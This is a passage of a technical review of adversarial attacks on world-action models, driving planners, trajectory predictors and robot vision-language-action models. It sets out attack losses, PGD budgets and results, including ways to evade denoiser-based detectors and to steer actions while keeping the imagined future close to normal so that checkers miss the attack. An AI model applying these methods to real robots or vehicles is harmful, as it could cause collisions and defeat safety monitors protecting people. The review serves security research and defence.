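The proposed repair uses a small network to estimate the actions between predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimates. This raised the success rate of a single search from 39% to 76% on Wall, and from 64% to 79% for LeWorldModel on Cube. However, the repair is unlikely to stop an attack on the goal picture, because the actions in a plan that really would take the block to the false goal can match the estimates perfectly.

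## World-action models: corrupting or steering the imagined future

LeWorldModel's planner proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their results. A world-action model produces both the actions and a short prediction of what the camera will see. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes one common design, in which a video model generates a possible future and a second module computes the movements that would produce it.

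This lets an attacker target the imagined future as well. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) found it easy to corrupt the prediction but hard to replace it with one they chose.

### Who uses the imagined future

One of the models they attacked was LingBot-VA, a robot model that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*. It works in a loop.

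1. Encode the camera frames as latent states.
2. Starting from random noise, generate the latent states of the next few frames.
3. Generate actions that would lead from the current frame to the predicted ones.
4. Carry out the actions, then replace the imagined frames in memory with real ones.

Chen and colleagues call such a policy reactive, because fresh observations keep correcting it. The same prediction can also go to a planner that compares imagined outcomes, or to a checker that blocks an action if its predicted outcome looks unsafe. Both decide before any real frame can show that the prediction is wrong.

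Checkers of this kind are more accurate with an imagined future. In *WAtcher* (2026), a checker judged a policy's proposed actions with 80.2% balanced accuracy from the current camera views alone, and 85.3% with an imagined future as well.

### The two losses

The attacker has white-box access and perturbs only the camera image, using PGD through the encoder and the world model. Let z_clean be the future that the model imagines from the clean image and z_adv the one it imagines from the perturbed image. The untargeted attack minimises

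−(1 − cos(z_adv, z_clean))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues call 1 − cos the corruption. This is a representation-divergence attack on predicted latent states instead of current ones.

The targeted attack minimises

‖z_adv − z_target‖²

where z_target is the future that the model imagines for a different instruction or scene. Its progress is the share of the original distance that the attack closes:

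gap closed = 1 − ‖z_adv − z_target‖ / ‖z_clean − z_target‖

A value of 1 means the attacker has reached the target, and a negative value means the attack has moved the future further from it.

### Corruption is easier than steering

The table shows the average corruption on LingBot-VA over five tasks.

| ε | Untargeted attack | Random noise | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.002 | 60 |
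| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.006 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.266 | 0.013 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.109 | 4 |

Chen and colleagues do not give the pixel scale for ε. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they often do in such models, an ε of 0.1 is about 13/255 and an ε of 0.8 is about 102/255, which would be plainly visible.

The corrupted futures contained smeared objects and ghosting when decoded into images. An attacker can also reuse a perturbation across scenes. One perturbation optimised on two tasks caused a corruption of 0.199 on two others, about five times as much as noise did.

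The targeted attack did best when only the instruction differed, closing 45% to 52% of the gap and fooling a checker in five of five tests, compared with one of five for noise. But these tests all used a single observation, and the clean future already had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the target. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) pursue the same kind of target by altering video frames so that a world model follows a different instruction in the same scene.

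When the target came from a different scene, the attack closed only 0.207 of the gap on average. It did not fool the checker in any of the eight cases, and the decoded frames still showed the original scene.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how many states count as a successful attack. Natural futures occupy a small part of the latent space, called the manifold. Almost any push away from the manifold corrupts the prediction, whereas a steering attack has to reach one particular point on it.

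This is plausible, but the headline figures for the two attacks aren't on a common scale. The factor of 60 comes from the smallest budget, where noise does almost nothing. Compared with noise, steering is also far stronger, since noise closed none of the gap to the other scene. The attacks differ in how far they must shift the prediction, since a modest shift ruins it but covers only part of the distance to another scene. The attacks on LeWorldModel, for example, could imitate a nearby scene, in which one object had moved slightly.

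Other limits may matter too. For the swapped instruction, raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.4 barely helped, and the gap closed stayed between 0.46 and 0.52. LingBot-VA also generates each future as a continuation of the current frame, so a perturbation that leaves the current scene recognisable may be unable to produce a different kitchen, regardless of how many wrong states there are.

### What the checkers measured

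The checker in the corruption tests accepts a future only if its cosine similarity to the clean future is above a threshold. At ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, it rejected every corrupted future and none of the futures with random noise.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this 100% rate follows partly from the definition, because the attack minimises the same similarity that the checker measures. The average similarity at this budget was about 0.80, well below the threshold. A checker on a real robot would also have no clean future to compare with while the camera was under attack.

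They therefore tried an independent classifier, which assigns an imagined future to the task whose typical future it most resembles. It made no errors on clean futures or under noise, but it misclassified 12% of corrupted futures, so most were still recognisable as the right task. It classified none of the eight futures steered towards another scene as the target task.

### Why the reactive policy kept working

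Corrupting the imagined future barely lowered LingBot-VA's success rate, from 97.8% of episodes without an attack to 96.6% under attack at ε = 0.8. These figures cover all ten tasks, with 143 to 190 episodes per condition. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to real observations correcting the policy's errors.

At budgets between 0.8 and 1.2, a fixed adversarial perturbation left success between 83% and 100%, but the random-noise control reduced it to zero, so the policy is not robust at those budgets. More likely, the attack changed the prediction in ways that had little effect on the actions.

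Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for this in *SteerTrace*. They attacked LingBot-VA with a loss on the action itself,

minimise E[(1/H) Σₕ (αₕ − a*)²]

where αₕ is one component of the robot's movement at step h and a* is the attacker's target for it, the largest value in the training data. A single fixed perturbation at 4/255, added to every frame of every task, cut success from between 92% and 100% to between 2% and 11% across four groups of tasks. On the long tasks that Chen and colleagues also used, success fell to 4%. Fresh observations did not save the policy, perhaps because the attacker perturbed those as well.

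Dai and colleagues then traced how the perturbation reached the actions by leaving the attack in place but giving the action generator the clean version of the imagined future. This removed 83% of the shift towards a*. An attack can therefore affect LingBot-VA's actions through the imagined future, although the loss used by Chen and colleagues did not exploit this.

Part of the reason may be that LingBot-VA's action generator normally works with imperfect predictions. Its developers trained it on partly noisy video, and at run time the model stops refining its predicted frames about halfway through.

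The direction of the change also matters. Dai and colleagues split the internal change caused by their attack into directions and ranked them by their share of its energy (its squared length). Across eight models, the first direction held 41% to 66% of the energy but reproduced at most 7% of the steering on its own. The next 15 together held only 11% to 18% of the energy, but removing them cancelled 73% of the steering in LingBot-VA and at least 96% in the other seven models. An attacker who maximises total change therefore has no reason to favour the directions that steer the robot.

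Some policies do not use their imagined future to choose actions. In RynnVLA-002, another model that Chen and colleagues attacked, the actions and the predicted images share a network, but neither is an input to the other. A second copy of the model still had 100% task success under perturbations optimised against the first copy's imagined future, whereas a direct attack on the actions reduced success to zero.

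Researchers disagree about how much a policy needs the prediction at run time. *Fast-WAM* (2026) found that a model trained to predict video could skip the prediction when acting and still compete with the best methods. *iWAM* (2026) later found that this model falls well behind on unseen tasks and environments.

A representation-divergence attack can still make a reactive policy fail completely. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) optimised a patch covering about 6.5% of the image to maximise the average change in the encoder's output. The patch cut the Fast-WAM model's success on 40 tasks from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch of the same size left it at 81.45%. The patch's pixels could take any value, and the attack altered the encoding of the current frame, which the actions depend on directly. Both differences may explain why this attack succeeded and the one on LingBot-VA's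 imagined future did not.

### The planner result and the isolation test

To test a system that does rely on predictions, Chen and colleagues used the robot policy from *LaDi-WM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes actions, predicts their results and uses the predictions to revise the actions. They added a small planner that samples four candidates every five steps, scores the predicted outcome of each and picks the best.

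Without an attack, the system succeeded in 11 of 20 trials (55%). The table gives its success rate with a perturbed camera image.

| ε | Random noise | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 65% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 40% | 0% |

The difference between 70% and 5% is far too large to be chance, even with only 20 trials per condition. But all the trials used the same task, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

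Chen and colleagues' isolation test contradicts their interpretation of this as the failure of a planner that trusts its imagined future. In the test, they gave the perturbed image to one part of the system at a time, at ε = 0.06.

| Steps that received the perturbed image | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Scoring the candidates | 60% |
| Carrying out the action | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The perturbed image did no measurable harm when only the scoring step used it. All the damage came through the execution step's vision, not the outer planning layer. The execution step uses the image directly and also to predict results when it revises its actions. Both uses share one encoder, so the test cannot separate their effects.

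The comparison therefore does not support the claim that planners are more exposed than reactive policies, because the failure arose inside the policy. The budget of 0.06 also makes the attack's effect harder to isolate, since noise alone lowered success to 40% at that level. Repeating the test at 0.01, where noise was harmless, would isolate the effect better.

The test also doesn't show that planners in general are robust. LaDi-WM's planner only chooses among four actions from the same policy, and the choice may seldom matter. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sampled four candidate actions from another world-action model at 48 decision points and ran each candidate to the end of the task. Only 6.3% of the decision points had both successful and failed candidates. Always choosing the best candidate would have raised the success rate from 69.3% to 72.9%. If LaDi-WM's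 candidates also usually succeed or fail together, scrambling their ranking can do little harm.

LeWorldModel's planner builds its whole plan by searching, so misleading the search changes what the robot does. The attack on LaDi-WM only maximised corruption, and a loss that raised the worst candidate's score would be a harder test of the planning layer.

### Detecting off-manifold futures

The world model's denoiser, which turns noise into video, may be able to detect corruption that pushes a future off the manifold. Chen and colleagues measure how large a change the denoiser predicts for the future frames at three low noise levels. A natural future should need little change, so the detector flags any future whose average predicted change exceeds a threshold. It needs no extra training and no clean copy for comparison.

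They report its accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted future scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On LingBot-VA, the AUC was 0.89 at ε = 0.1 and 1.00 at 0.2 and 0.4. At ε = 0.1, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate caught 62% of corrupted futures.

These tests covered eight tasks. When Chen and colleagues used the denoiser as a safety gate in a larger test of 179 samples, its AUC was only 0.771. Attacking the gate also lowered the system's effective success rate by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the false-alarm rate. Even when a checker correctly rejects corrupted futures, an attacker can use those rejections to stop the robot from working.

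An attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it by minimising

−corruption + λ · (detector score)

where a larger λ puts more weight on staying undetected. Chen and colleagues tested this on four tasks. Clean futures had an average detector score of 0.369.

| λ | AUC | Detector score | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.562 | 0.279 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.407 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.345 | 0.156 |
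| 8 | 0.06 | 0.337 | 0.064 |

They conclude that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up corruption. This overstates a real trade-off. At λ = 2, the detector did worse than guessing, yet the attack kept 56% of its original corruption. The remaining corruption was still greater than what the plain attack achieved at ε = 0.05, the setting that produced the "60 times" figure.

At λ = 8, the corrupted futures had unusually low scores, so a detector that also flagged low scores would catch most of them. The attacker could respond by aiming for the average clean score. Judging by the table, this would require a λ between 0.5 and 2 and produce a corruption between 0.156 and 0.241.

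Chen and colleagues report no detector results for targeted steering. By their explanation, a perfectly steered future would lie on the manifold, so the detector should miss it. A partly steered future might fall between two natural ones, where the detector could catch it. Even without an attacker, *MEND* (2026) points out, a world model can predict a latent state that is plausible as a vector but decodes to a scene that never happens.

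An attacker can also change the action while keeping the imagined future close to normal. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tests this with an attack that maximises action error while penalising changes to the imagined future. The attack reduced one model's success rate from 98.1% to 63.0%, while random noise reduced it to 71.0%. In a separate comparison, however, adding the penalty reduced the average change in the imagined future by only 7%.

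Dai and colleagues got much better results by adding a similar penalty to their targeted action loss. On a version of Fast-WAM that does use its imagined future, success fell to 1% or less, while the future stayed closer to the clean prediction than it did under random noise. After one set of actions, the robot's hand was on average 13.3 cm from where it would otherwise have been, but the imagined future showed only 14% of the visible change. Nobody has yet run the denoiser detector on this attack. A checker that examines only the imagined future would have little evidence of the attack, so it would also need to test whether the proposed actions lead to that future.

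## Driving planners: causing collisions or maximising planning error

LaDi-WM's planner chose among only four candidate actions, and perturbing the image it used for scoring did no measurable harm. Some planners for self-driving cars choose among thousands of candidate paths, usually including a few dangerous ones. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four driving planners with DERAIL, an attack whose loss describes dangerous driving, and compared it with three generic losses at the same budget.

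### How a scoring head picks a path

All four planners turn camera images into a path in the same way.

1. An encoder converts the left, front and right camera images into a feature map Z that represents the scene from above.
2. The planner takes a fixed set of candidate paths, the same for every scene.
3. One or more scoring heads, which are networks that read Z, give each candidate v a score ℓᵥ.
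4. The planner returns the candidate with the highest score. Nothing checks that path for collisions afterwards.

DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates, which a diffusion model refines in two steps before scoring. The other three planners belong to the GTRS family. GTRS-DP scores 4,096 candidates with a single head trained to imitate recorded driving. GTRS-Aug (8,192 candidates) and GTRS-Dense (16,384) add heads that predict collisions, departures from the road and other safety measures. These heads use the same features as the imitation head, so a perturbed image can also distort their predictions.

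Let m be the gap between the scores of the chosen safe path and some dangerous path. If a change of size 1 in Z can change any score by at most L, the dangerous path can overtake the safe one only if

‖ΔZ‖ > m / (2L)

because the attack can at best lower one score and raise the other by L‖ΔZ‖. Bouzidi and colleagues call a change of this size sufficient for the switch. It is only necessary, since L limits how far the scores can move and doesn't guarantee that they move that far. Having thousands of candidates makes m small for some dangerous path, but it also leaves many harmless paths close to the top. A generic attack may change the path without making it dangerous.

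### A loss that describes dangerous driving

Choosing the highest score has no useful gradient, so DERAIL works on a weighted average of all the candidate paths,

τ̂ = Σᵥ pᵥ τᵥ, with pᵥ = softmax(βℓ)ᵥ

where β controls how strongly the average favours high scores. Write xₜ and yₜ for the forward and sideways position of this average path at waypoint t, and Δₜ for the distance from one waypoint to the next. The attacker maximises a weighted sum of three terms.

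| Term | Formula | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forward aggression | (1/T) Σ xₜ − γ Σ \|yₜ\| | Drive far ahead without swerving |
| Boundary push | (1/T) Σ \|yₜ\| + μ max \|yₜ\| | Drift sideways, off the road or into the wrong lane |
| Sudden braking | −(1/(T−1)) Σ Δₜ + λ Σ (Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁)² | Slow down, with abrupt changes of speed |

The attack is meant to cause an unsafe event, but its surrogate loss rewards kinds of movement that often lead to one. None of the loss terms refers to another vehicle or to the edge of the road, so on an empty motorway the forward term would only make the car speed.

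The terms also conflict with one another. The forward aggression term rewards distance, which the braking term penalises, and penalises swerving, which the boundary term rewards. At a steady speed over eight waypoints, the average forward position is 4.5 times the average step between waypoints, so with equal weights the forward term would outweigh the braking term's penalty on distance.

The advantage over an untargeted loss appears in the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the path, the push on each candidate's score is

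β pᵥ g · (τᵥ − τ̂)

so a candidate gains most if it already has a fair probability and is more dangerous than the average path. Take the earlier example of a car approaching an obstacle, where the probabilities were 0.49 for braking, 0.40 for steering and 0.11 for accelerating. The standard untargeted loss pushed steering nearly four times as hard as accelerating. Suppose the three paths cover 5, 20 and 40 metres, with an average of about 15. A loss that rewards distance then pushes accelerating about a third harder than steering (0.11 × 25 against 0.40 × 5).

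For GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, the average uses only the imitation head's scores. The attack therefore doesn't directly target the safety heads that help choose the final path, but it can still disturb them through the shared features.

### The generic losses

Untargeted PGD maximises the planner's training loss, using the recorded correct path and other labels. The encoder attack is a representation-divergence attack on the planner's image features. The third baseline adapts DP-Attacker, which *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) introduced for robots.

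A diffusion policy starts from random noise and turns it into a sequence of actions over many denoising steps, guided by the camera image. Computing gradients through the whole chain is slow, so DP-Attacker uses one step at a time. It takes a good action sequence τ*, adds known noise εₖ at noise level k, and makes the network worse at recovering that noise:

maximise E‖ε_θ(τ* + εₖ, k, x + δ) − εₖ‖²

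where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The targeted version replaces τ* with a bad action sequence chosen by the attacker and minimises the same error, so that the network favours the bad sequence.

The targeted attack caused more failures than the untargeted one when the attacker computed a new perturbation for every frame. On a lifting task, a robot that always succeeded without an attack succeeded in 2% of runs under the targeted attack and 62% under the untargeted one. When the attacker used one fixed perturbation for all frames, the untargeted attack caused more failures, and the robot succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 94% under the targeted attack. These figures measure only task success, so they don't show whether the robot made the movement the attacker chose.

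Bouzidi and colleagues adapted only the untargeted version. They maximise the planner's whole training loss with the network in training mode, starting from a random perturbation. GTRS-Aug chooses from a list and has no denoising to disrupt, so the adapted attack against it is close to untargeted PGD.

### Collisions and off-road driving

Each attacker had white-box access and ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 on the front camera. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned path caused a collision, then the percentage in which it left the drivable area.

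| Attack | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 3.5 | 9.5 / 0.4 | 7.9 / 1.0 |
| Untargeted PGD | 9.1 / 6.7 | 29.8 / 27.2 | 30.7 / 20.7 | 8.0 / 10.7 |
| Encoder attack | 1.0 / 2.1 | 16.0 / 15.9 | 11.2 / 17.0 | 5.7 / 10.0 |
| DP-Attacker | 21.0 / 10.1 | 17.9 / 19.2 | 30.8 / 20.3 | 7.5 / 10.7 |
| DERAIL | 38.4 / 32.0 | 50.7 / 60.4 | 45.0 / 47.9 | 25.8 / 10.5 |

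DERAIL caused the most collisions on every planner. It differed most clearly from the generic attacks on GTRS-Dense, where they lowered the overall driving score by 16% to 19% but left collisions at or below the clean rate. The generic attacks still caused serious failures on this planner, making the car leave the road as often as DERAIL did.

The encoder attack had almost no effect on DiffusionDrive. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that two denoising steps leave the scoring head enough margin to recover from corrupted features. The attack may also have failed to get started if it began at the clean image, as latent drift did in the Dreamer benchmark. Bouzidi and colleagues give the starting point for the other three attacks but not this one. On GTRS-Aug, where the encoder attack clearly worked, it raised the off-road rate to 17% but raised the collision rate by less than two percentage points.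 This pattern fits an attack that disturbs the path without pushing it in a particular direction.

The pixel attacks have no matched-noise control, so the table doesn't show how much damage random noise at 8/255 would do. Bouzidi and colleagues did run a control for a patch placed digitally on a nearby vehicle. One optimised patch per driving log raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, while a random patch raised it to 2.2%. On GTRS-DP, the optimised patch raised the collision rate only from 9.3% to 10.7%. The patches hardly affected off-road rates, even though the loss used to optimise them included the boundary term.

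Bouzidi and colleagues also report a 100% attack success rate for DERAIL on every planner. They count an attack as successful if it lowers the driving score at all. On one log, a random patch also reached 100% against GTRS-Aug, although it lowered the score by only 0.01% and did not change the collision rate.

### Which way the gradients point

To explain why DERAIL caused more collisions than DP-Attacker, Bouzidi and colleagues built a separate loss that measures how close a plan comes to a collision. They then computed the cosine similarity between each attack's gradient g and the gradient g_c of the collision loss, both with respect to the input image:

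cos(g, g_c) = g · g_c / (‖g‖ ‖g_c‖)

A value of 0 means that a small step along g has no first-order effect on the collision loss.

On two driving logs, DERAIL's average similarity was 0.354 and 0.502, while DP-Attacker's was −0.017 and −0.065. Raising the planner's training loss evidently changes the image in a direction that has little to do with collisions. This supports the explanation that the choice of loss matters, and is useful evidence because the two attacks also differ in their starting point and in the mode in which the network runs.

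However, an attack whose gradient is at right angles to the collision gradient can still cause collisions. DP-Attacker raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1% to 21%. Over 20 steps, an attack can change the plan so much that some of the resulting paths hit something by accident. The similarity is also measured before PGD reduces the gradients to their signs, so it is only a guide to the actual steps.

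The obvious next attack would follow the collision gradient directly. Bouzidi and colleagues had that gradient but report no results for such an attack, so it is unclear whether describing dangerous driving in three terms works better than minimising the distance to another car.

### When the terms conflict

Bouzidi and colleagues removed each term in turn on a smaller set of scenes. The table again gives collision and off-road percentages.

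| Loss | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DERAIL | 63.3 / 40.5 | 66.5 / 82.3 | 60.8 / 29.1 | 48.7 / 5.1 |
| No forward aggression | 40.5 / 38.0 | 53.2 / 53.2 | 44.3 / 32.9 | 17.7 / 13.9 |
| No boundary push | 46.8 / 3.8 | 59.5 / 31.6 | 58.9 / 15.2 | 43.0 / 3.8 |
| No sudden braking | 63.9 / 36.7 | 70.9 / 77.2 | 55.7 / 27.8 | 57.0 / 3.8 |

On GTRS-DP, removing the braking term raised the collision rate from 66.46% to 70.89%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 79 scenes, so the difference amounts to three or four scenes and could be chance. The collision rate rose by eight percentage points on GTRS-Dense and fell by five on GTRS-Aug. Off-road rates fell on all four planners. An attacker who cares only about collisions would probably do better without the braking term on some planners, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

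The forward term shows a clearer conflict on GTRS-Dense. Removing the term raised the off-road rate from 5.1% to 13.9% but reduced collisions from 48.7% to 17.7%. This is expected from the formulas, since the forward term penalises the sideways movement that takes a car off the road.

More optimisation can also increase one type of failure but not another. On GTRS-Aug, collisions rose from 31.65% after five PGD iterations to 60.76% after fifty. The off-road rate peaked at 45.57% after thirty iterations and fell to 44.30% after fifty. That drop corresponds to a single scene, though Bouzidi and colleagues see a mild tension between the two outcomes.

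Another of their tests compared a fresh perturbation for every frame with one fixed perturbation for all frames. On GTRS-DP, the fixed perturbation caused fewer collisions (44.7% against 54.1%), even though it lowered the driving score slightly more (by 75.6% against 73.8%) and caused more off-road driving (68.9% against 51.7%).

### Pushing steering and speed in a chosen direction

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) combines conflicting objectives by adjusting their weights during the attack rather than keeping them fixed. The models it attacks output steering and acceleration directly instead of choosing a path. The attacker computes one perturbation for a whole driving video and tries to make the car steer right and speed up at the same time.

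For each control i, the loss to minimise is

(1/β) exp(−dᵢ (mᵢ(x + δ) − mᵢ(x)) / β)

where mᵢ is the model's output and dᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on the intended direction. The exponential gives the largest push to frames in which the output has barely moved or has moved the wrong way. After each step, UniAda compares how strongly the two controls influence the perturbation and how far each loss has fallen, then shifts weight to the control that is lagging.

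On simulated videos with a budget of 2/255, UniAda turned one model's steering by an average of 29.2° and raised its speed by 22.3 km/h. It turned a second model's steering by 25.6°. The attack had much less effect on MotionTransformer, which Zhang, Keung and colleagues tested on real videos at 5/255. Steering changed by an average of 3.5° and speed by 11.0 km/h, and only 33.5% of frames passed the lowest steering threshold, 3.5°. MotionTransformer also receives a measure of motion between frames, which the attacker could not alter directly.

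UniAda's average effect was in the intended direction in all seven real videos, but other attacks sometimes had the opposite effect. DeepManeuver steered left instead of right in four videos, and DeepBillboard did so in three. Zhang, Keung and colleagues suggest that DeepBillboard did this because it updates its perturbation using the size of the steering error but ignores the sign. A version of UniAda with equal weights slowed the car in three videos, and its average change in speed was only 1.1 km/h.

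These misses are visible because the error measure is signed. In one video, UniAda steered 0.74° to the right, while DeepManeuver steered 4.16° to the left. A measure of absolute error would probably have ranked DeepManeuver first. The experiment did not measure collisions.

### Plans that nobody drives

UniAda's tests use recorded video, so an altered steering command never changes the next frame. DERAIL's tests go only slightly further, with a simulator that drives the car along the planner's output. The appendix of *Off the Rails* calls this scoring closed-loop, but for evaluating an attack it is open-loop, because the planner receives no new images and never replans. The surrounding traffic also moves as it did in the recording, regardless of what the car does.

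A collision rate of 50.7% means that about half of the attacked plans would cause a collision if the car followed them without replanning. In closed-loop driving, a clean frame half a second later might let the planner brake. But an attacker who controlled the camera could perturb that frame too, and the fixed-perturbation results suggest that the attacker would not need to compute a new perturbation each time.

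*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a closed-loop test for similar driving models that uses adversarial traffic instead of altered pixels. The tested model first drives among vehicles that replay a recording. The platform then gives nearby vehicles new paths, chosen to be plausible, smooth and likely to cause a collision with the tested car, preferably an early one. Running DERAIL's perturbations in a similar closed loop would show how many dangerous plans lead to crashes.

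### Fooling a forecast of another car's path

Many driving systems predict where other road users will go before choosing a path. An attacker driving another car can mislead the victim's prediction by slightly changing how that car moves. The perturbation is a shift in the car's past positions, measured in metres, rather than a change to pixels.

Untargeted attacks usually maximise displacement error. Average displacement error is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions, and final displacement error is the distance at the last predicted moment. Researchers also use these measures to score attacks on driving policies. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), PGD raised one policy's average error at a crossing from 0.05 to 3.2 metres. The worst paths were often smooth but left the lane or overshot a turn.

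Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, argued that the prediction with the largest error may point into a lane where it endangers nobody. Their attacker chooses a false path Y and minimises

Σ wₜ ‖Pₜ − Yₜ‖

where P is the victim's prediction and the weights wₜ increase towards the end of the path. The attacker's car must stay within a metre of its normal positions and within the usual range of speeds and accelerations. Across two predictors and two datasets, the predictions ended up 0.03 to 0.28 metres from the false path on average.

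That is precise control, but the false paths were close to the real ones, on average 0.9 to 2.7 metres away. In the easiest case, the attacker could shift the car's past positions by at least as much as the false path differed from the real one. Tan and colleagues also attacked only the predictor. They argue that the false prediction could make other cars accelerate or leave their lane, but they did not connect the predictor to a planner.

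Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) compared displacement error with two collision-related losses. They used 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, each with an automated car approaching from the opposite direction. The predictor takes 1.2 seconds of movement as input and predicts the next 1.2 seconds.

- The false-positive loss minimises the distance between the turning car's predicted path and the automated car's real path. Success means that the victim expects a collision that will not happen.
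- The false-negative loss looks for a future path on which the turning car really hits the automated car, while keeping the prediction close to the original one. Success means that the victim does not expect the collision.

The table shows results when the attacker edits positions freely within 0.9 metres, and when the attacker changes acceleration and steering within realistic limits. "Predicted collisions" is the share of predicted paths that hit the automated car, and "real collision course" is the share of cases in which the attacker's actual path hits it.

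| Loss | What the attacker changes | Average displacement error | Predicted collisions | Real collision course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | 0.115 m | 1.5% | – |
| Displacement error | Positions | 4.045 m | 0.7% | – |
| Displacement error | Acceleration and steering | 1.030 m | 1.4% | – |
| Displacement error | The same, with limits on the future path | 0.250 m | 2.1% | – |
| False positive | Positions | 1.371 m | 2.0% | – |
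| False positive | Acceleration and steering, with limits on the future path | 0.295 m | 2.0% | – |
| False negative | Positions | 0.562 m | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| False negative | Acceleration and steering | 0.123 m | 1.8% | 72.3% |

Maximising displacement error made the predictions 35 times worse but halved the predicted collisions. Schumann and colleagues explain that a prediction can become so wrong that it has the turning car take a wide path around the automated car. When they limited the future path, the error shrank and predicted collisions rose.

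The false-positive loss was little more effective at increasing predicted collisions, raising them only from 1.5% to about 2%. With limits on the future path, maximising displacement error produced just as many predicted collisions, so the targeted loss gave no advantage here, perhaps because few believable left turns within 1.2 seconds would hit the automated car.

The largest displacement errors come from unrealistic paths. Editing positions freely produced average accelerations above 50 metres per second squared, more than five times gravity. No ordinary car could drive those paths, and a simple acceleration check would catch them.

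Displacement error does not reveal the most dangerous attack in the table, which uses the false-negative loss with realistic controls. The error was 0.123 metres, almost the same as without an attack, because Schumann and colleagues measure it against the turning car's original path. Under the attack, the car leaves that path and heads for a collision while the predictor still forecasts the original turn.

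It is less clear how much the adversarial perturbation contributed to that result. The attacker shifted the car's past positions by at most 7 centimetres on average, but could then freely choose a different future path. The predictor would mispredict any driver who behaved normally and then suddenly turned into the automated car. A control in which the attacker changed only the future path would show how much the altered past adds, but Schumann and colleagues do not report one.

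*DTP-Attack* (2026) has two separate attack objectives. One is to create a false intention by making a car that is driving straight appear to be turning, and the other is to maximise displacement error. The attacker needs only the predictor's outputs.

A false prediction harms the victim only if the victim's planner reacts badly to it. In one example from *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), camouflage on another car shifted its detected position by 0.42, 0.77 and 1.16 metres over three frames, so the car seemed to drift towards the victim's path and the victim gave up overtaking. In another case, the victim braked hard, which could be dangerous with a car close behind. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, notes that a tracking error leads to a collision or hard braking only if the affected object is close to the victim and interacting with it.

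### Plausible detector errors that lead to collisions

An attacker can also search for the detection errors that would most endanger a particular planner. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trains a generative model to imitate an object detector's mistakes, such as misplaced or missing vehicles. It then searches the model's latent space for errors that bring the planned path as close as possible to another road user. To keep the errors plausible, the search must stay within κ standard deviations of the most likely error pattern, and the loss penalises unlikely errors. A limit on pixel changes does not ensure that detection errors are plausible.

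Here the loss directly includes the targeted event. The planner learned from human driving, and the test used real scenes from the nuScenes dataset. The table compares collision rates under the attack with those for the most likely error pattern without an attack.

| Detector imitated | Average displacement error, no attack | Collisions, no attack | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
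| DETR3D | 1.22 m | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 1.24 m | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 1.25 m | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The largest relative increase was 85%, for BEVFormer, but this meant that fewer than three more scenes in a hundred ended in a collision. As in DERAIL's tests, a plan counts as a collision if it would hit something, and the tests do not run the plan in a closed loop. The attack can make up to five attempts of 100 steps per scene. Hanselmann and colleagues do not report how many collisions the same number of random draws from the error model would find, so part of the increase may come from the repeated attempts.

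Displacement error here is the distance between the planner's path and the path a human driver took. Without an attack, it averaged more than a metre, yet fewer than 4% of plans led to a collision. A planner can therefore have a large average error and still produce mostly safe plans. Hanselmann and colleagues do not report the displacement error under attack, so their results cannot show whether the plans that collided were also unusually far from human driving.

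The attack mainly changed the car's speed, causing it to brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect this is because much of the training data consists of driving straight ahead. DERAIL's forward term also contributed most to collisions on all four planners. In both experiments, changing the planned speed seems to have caused collisions more easily than changing the steering.

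## Robot vision-language-action models: failed tasks or attacker-chosen actions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model lets a user tell a robot in words what to do. Most research on attacking these models counts an attack as successful if the robot fails its task. Freezing, flailing and picking up the wrong object all count as failures, so the failure rate doesn't show whether the attacker controlled what the robot did.

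### From an image and an instruction to a movement

OpenVLA, the usual victim, works in a loop.

1. Two vision encoders turn the camera image into a grid of embeddings, vectors that each describe one small square of the image.
2. A projector converts these embeddings into the form that a language model uses for words.
3. The language model reads them together with the instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs seven tokens.
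4. A decoder turns the tokens into seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper.
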